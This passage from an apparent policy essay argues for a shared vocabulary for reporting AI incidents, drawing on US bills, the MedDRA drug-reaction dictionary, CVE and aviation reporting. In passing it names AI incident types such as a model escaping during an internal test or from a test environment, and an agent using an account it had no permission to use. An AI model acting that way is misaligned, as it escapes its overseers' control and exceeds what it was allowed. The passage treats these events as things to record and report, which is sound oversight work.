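Another proposal, the AI Incident Reporting Act, would cover dangerous capabilities as well as security breaches and safety incidents, according to *Rep. Moran Introduces AI Incident Reporting Act*, from Rep. Nathaniel Moran's office. Developers would have seven days to report. PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* reports that the Commerce Department would set the reporting thresholds in consultation with developers and other experts. Developers would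 therefore help set the thresholds that bind them. This may be reasonable given how much they know, but the department would need to keep the final decision.

The bills' treatment of state law changed quickly. The July version of the FRONTIER Act barred states from imposing new duties on incident reporting, and its summary listed the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) presented a uniform national standard as a way to prevent a patchwork of rules. A separate Senate draft in September would also have overridden state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

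Opponents thought uniformity would sacrifice too much. Bullock considered the Great American AI Act otherwise the best federal proposal so far, but judged that its sweeping override of state laws made it harmful on balance as written. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups urged the Senate to set a strong minimum standard and let states go further.

Hashim and colleagues compare the three main bills: the SAFE AI Act, a revised FRONTIER Act and the MONITOR Act, which would require government approval before a company released an advanced model. None of the three would override stronger state laws. Rep. Sara Jacobs, a sponsor of the SAFE AI Act, calls it "a floor – not a ceiling" in her office's 2026 statement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*.

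If one of these bills passed, American developers would have to follow a federal definition and several state ones. An override would have imposed a single American definition, though not a global one. Without an override, a shared vocabulary would be more useful because it would be the only link between the different reports.

### MedDRA and side effects of drugs

Drug companies face much the same conflict of interest as AI developers, but they use a common vocabulary, the Medical Dictionary for Regulatory Activities (MedDRA). Companies and regulators use it to record the side effects of medicines, including those that could lead to lawsuits or force a product off the market.

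American, Japanese and European organisations used different dictionaries to code drug reactions before MedDRA, so a company that sold a drug in several regions might have to code the same reaction several times. In the 1990s the body now called the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), in which drug regulators and industry associations write technical rules together, developed MedDRA from a dictionary that Britain's regulator had created.

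MedDRA has five levels, and "heart attack" is one of more than 80,000 terms at the lowest. It belongs to the preferred term "myocardial infarction", which sits under ischaemic coronary artery disorders, then coronary artery disorders, then cardiac disorders, one of 27 groups at the top. So a company can record a reaction in words close to the doctor's, and a regulator can count it at any level.

A committee of regulators and industry associations oversees MedDRA, with the World Health Organization as an observer. A contractor maintains the terms and decides on requests for new ones. It releases a new version every March and September, but changes the upper levels of the hierarchy only in March. Editors keep outdated low-level terms in the files but mark them as no longer current. Regulators use MedDRA for free, while companies pay according to their revenue. Users may not add local terms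 or rearrange the hierarchy, so MedDRA is stricter than SNOMED CT.

Drug companies had little choice about adopting MedDRA, because without it they couldn't do business normally in some of their largest markets. The EU and Japan require MedDRA codes in electronic reports of side effects, and the US Food and Drug Administration uses them in its own database.

MedDRA also has an advantage that an AI vocabulary could copy. Whether a company must report a reaction quickly depends largely on facts recorded separately from the reaction's name, such as whether the patient died or went to hospital. A company that coded a heart attack as "chest pain" would still have to report it quickly if the patient was hospitalized.

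The choice of term can still affect how quickly a company must report. In the US, the 15-day deadline applies to serious reactions that the drug's label doesn't mention. If the label lists chest pain but not heart attacks, coding a heart attack as chest pain could mean the deadline doesn't apply. A vague term can also hide a pattern. In a 1990s trial of the antidepressant paroxetine in teenagers, the manufacturer recorded suicidal thoughts and acts under "emotional lability", a term from an older dictionary. Independent researchers later recoded the trial's records with MedDRA and found more suicidal events than the original paper had reported.

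The researchers couldn't have discovered that with a better dictionary alone. They also needed the records, which they got only many years later. AI regulators would be in a worse position than drug regulators, because doctors and patients can report a side effect themselves, but nobody outside a developer may know that a model escaped during an internal test.

### CVE and software flaws

Software companies also record their own failures, using a system called CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures). Since 1999, CVE has assigned a number to each publicly known security flaw, such as CVE-2021-44228 for a severe flaw in the widely used software Log4j. CVE identifies individual flaws, so it resembles a catalogue of incidents more than a vocabulary of incident types, but it is still useful evidence of whether rivals will share identifiers.

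MITRE, an American non-profit, runs CVE with money from the US government. More than 400 organisations can issue CVE numbers, including Microsoft, Google and other companies that number flaws in their own products. A vendor might prefer not to number an embarrassing flaw, but a researcher who found it can appeal to another organisation in the system or publish the details anyway. This outside pressure is largely missing for AI models that a company uses only internally.

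On 15 April 2025, MITRE warned CVE's board that its government contract to run CVE would end the next day. If CVE had stopped, security teams would have lost their usual way of checking that they were discussing the same flaw. The US cybersecurity agency extended the contract for 11 months at the last moment.

The scare encouraged alternatives. Some members of CVE's board announced a foundation to make CVE independent of any single government. Luxembourg's computer emergency centre proposed GCVE, in which organisations issue numbers without asking a central body. The EU opened its own vulnerability database in May, although a 2022 law had already required one.

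The alternatives all kept the existing CVE numbers. The EU's database lists the CVE number beside its own, and GCVE reserves a prefix for existing CVE numbers, so a security team can move between them without losing its records. CVE's content is free to copy, which made a replacement easy to start and limited the damage a collapse could have done. A country that leaves SNOMED International is in a much harder position because it can't develop its old copy further.

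### Whether Chinese developers would take part

Chinese and Western governments disagree about whether some events matter. Wei and Heim write that China's 2023 rules on generative AI require companies to report "illegal content" to the government. In China that includes political material that would be legal in the US or Europe. A shared term for illegal content wouldn't be useful, because it would mean something different in each country. A term for copying model weights wouldn't have this problem.

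Chinese organisations have joined common systems when they needed them for business or regulation. China's drug regulator became a member of ICH in 2017 and has since phased in MedDRA for safety reports, even though mainland China isn't a member of SNOMED International. Huawei and Alibaba can both issue CVE numbers.

People in China and the United States used the same CVE number for the Log4j flaw, even though each country's authorities wanted to hear about flaws first. An engineer at Alibaba's cloud business found the flaw in November 2021 and reported it to the American foundation that maintains the software. A Chinese ministry then suspended its information-sharing partnership with the business for six months because the company hadn't promptly told the ministry too.

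AI would probably follow the same pattern. Chinese developers that want to sell models in Europe have a commercial reason to learn whatever terms EU regulators require. They are much less likely to send details of their failures to a database that American officials can read. The Chinese government would also distrust a vocabulary controlled by NIST, as Washington would distrust one controlled from Beijing. It is therefore realistic to expect developers to use the shared codes, but not to hand over their incident reports.

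### One vocabulary or several

The best argument for one vocabulary is that the worst incidents are rare. If 12 thefts of model weights around the world in a year were recorded as five cases in one vocabulary, four in another and three in a third, each regulator would see a handful of unrelated cases. If one vocabulary also counted break-ins in which nothing was copied and the others didn't, nobody could say whether 12 was more than the year before.

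Aviation shows that several reporting systems can work together well, provided that people can tell when two reports describe the same event. A study cited by Wei and Heim estimated that airlines and others reported 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft to the US Federal Aviation Administration. Most reports came through one central system, but at least ten others contributed. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports and added information to another 7% that duplicated reports from elsewhere.

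A single vocabulary has two weaknesses, but neither favours having several. A shared code doesn't make governments exchange confidential reports, so the 12 thefts might stay in separate files anyway, but regulators could at least publish comparable totals without releasing the reports. A single vocabulary would also spread its mistakes to everyone, though editors are more likely to discover an ambiguous term when many people are using it.

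The main argument for competing vocabularies is that nobody knows yet which distinctions will matter. Two NIST staff members proposed categories for AI incidents in May 2026, and by October their agency needed a new term. A compulsory vocabulary from 2024 might have lacked any good term for the most discussed incidents of 2026. Competing vocabularies would also let people try several approaches, and would prevent a single government or a few developers from controlling the language everyone uses.

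Cybersecurity offers some support for this. One scheme scores how severe a software flaw is, another estimates how likely attackers are to exploit it within 30 days, and a US government list records which flaws attackers have already used. Security teams can choose among them or combine them, and competition has probably improved all three.

But those schemes compete only over how to judge a flaw, because they all identify flaws by CVE number. If AI vocabularies also competed over the names of events, a developer could pick the one that made its record look best, and somebody would have to recode old reports whenever a vocabulary fell out of use.

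Researchers and regulators could safely disagree about severity, causes and capability thresholds while sharing names for events. New and disputed terms such as "loss of control" are harder. For these, the vocabulary's owner could publish two or three definitions side by side, each with its own number, and wait to see which one people could apply consistently. That would be untidy, but better than choosing a definition too early.

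### What a small core would need

The core could start with perhaps 20 or 30 events that people can describe without much interpretation, such as unauthorised copying of weights, escape from a test environment, and an agent's use of an account it had no permission to use. Even a list this short would probably fail unless an important regulator made the codes compulsory after tests showed that people could apply them. The EU and Japan made MedDRA compulsory. For AI, the EU is again the most likely to go first, because it already imposes reporting duties and few leading developers would give up its market.

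The US could do the same without writing codes into law. *A Five-Layer Framework for AI Governance* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) recommends that governments set the duty and leave the details to standards bodies. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have let a Commerce Department official set the format of reports by regulation, which would have been enough. An approval system like the MONITOR Act's would give the government even more leverage, since a company that wanted to release a model would find it hard to refuse to use the required format.

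Developers would also need some protection when they chose an unflattering code. Otherwise their legal departments would have to review every code and would favour the vaguest one available. Under US rules, a drug company's report of a suspected side effect is not an admission that the drug caused it. AI laws could treat incident codes the same way and reserve the heaviest penalties for hiding an event or describing it falsely.

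If a developer is given protection, someone from outside the company should still compare a sample of its codes with the original logs. Suppose a developer files 40 reports and gives five of them a misleadingly mild code. An auditor who checked eight reports at random would have about a 69% chance of finding at least one of the five. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House task force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors, who could do this work. Because the developers would pay these auditors, a regulator should recheck some of their findings.

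CVE nearly lost its funding because it depended on one government's budget, so the vocabulary's owner should have several sources of money. Its licence should let anyone keep using the existing codes if the owner failed. Free use would make it easier for Chinese developers to adopt the codes for reports to their own authorities. A large country could still leave, but it would have little reason to assign new codes to events that its own companies had already recorded.

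Developers and regulators would find it harder to keep shared terms for capabilities than for events, because a capability threshold can determine when a company may release its next model. Developers have less to gain from disputing whether somebody copied a file, especially once the police or a customer also know about it. A common core of terms for such events is therefore more likely than not to last if the EU or the US requires it. Without a requirement, developers would probably use the shared terms for routine failures and their own terms for the failures that could harm them most.
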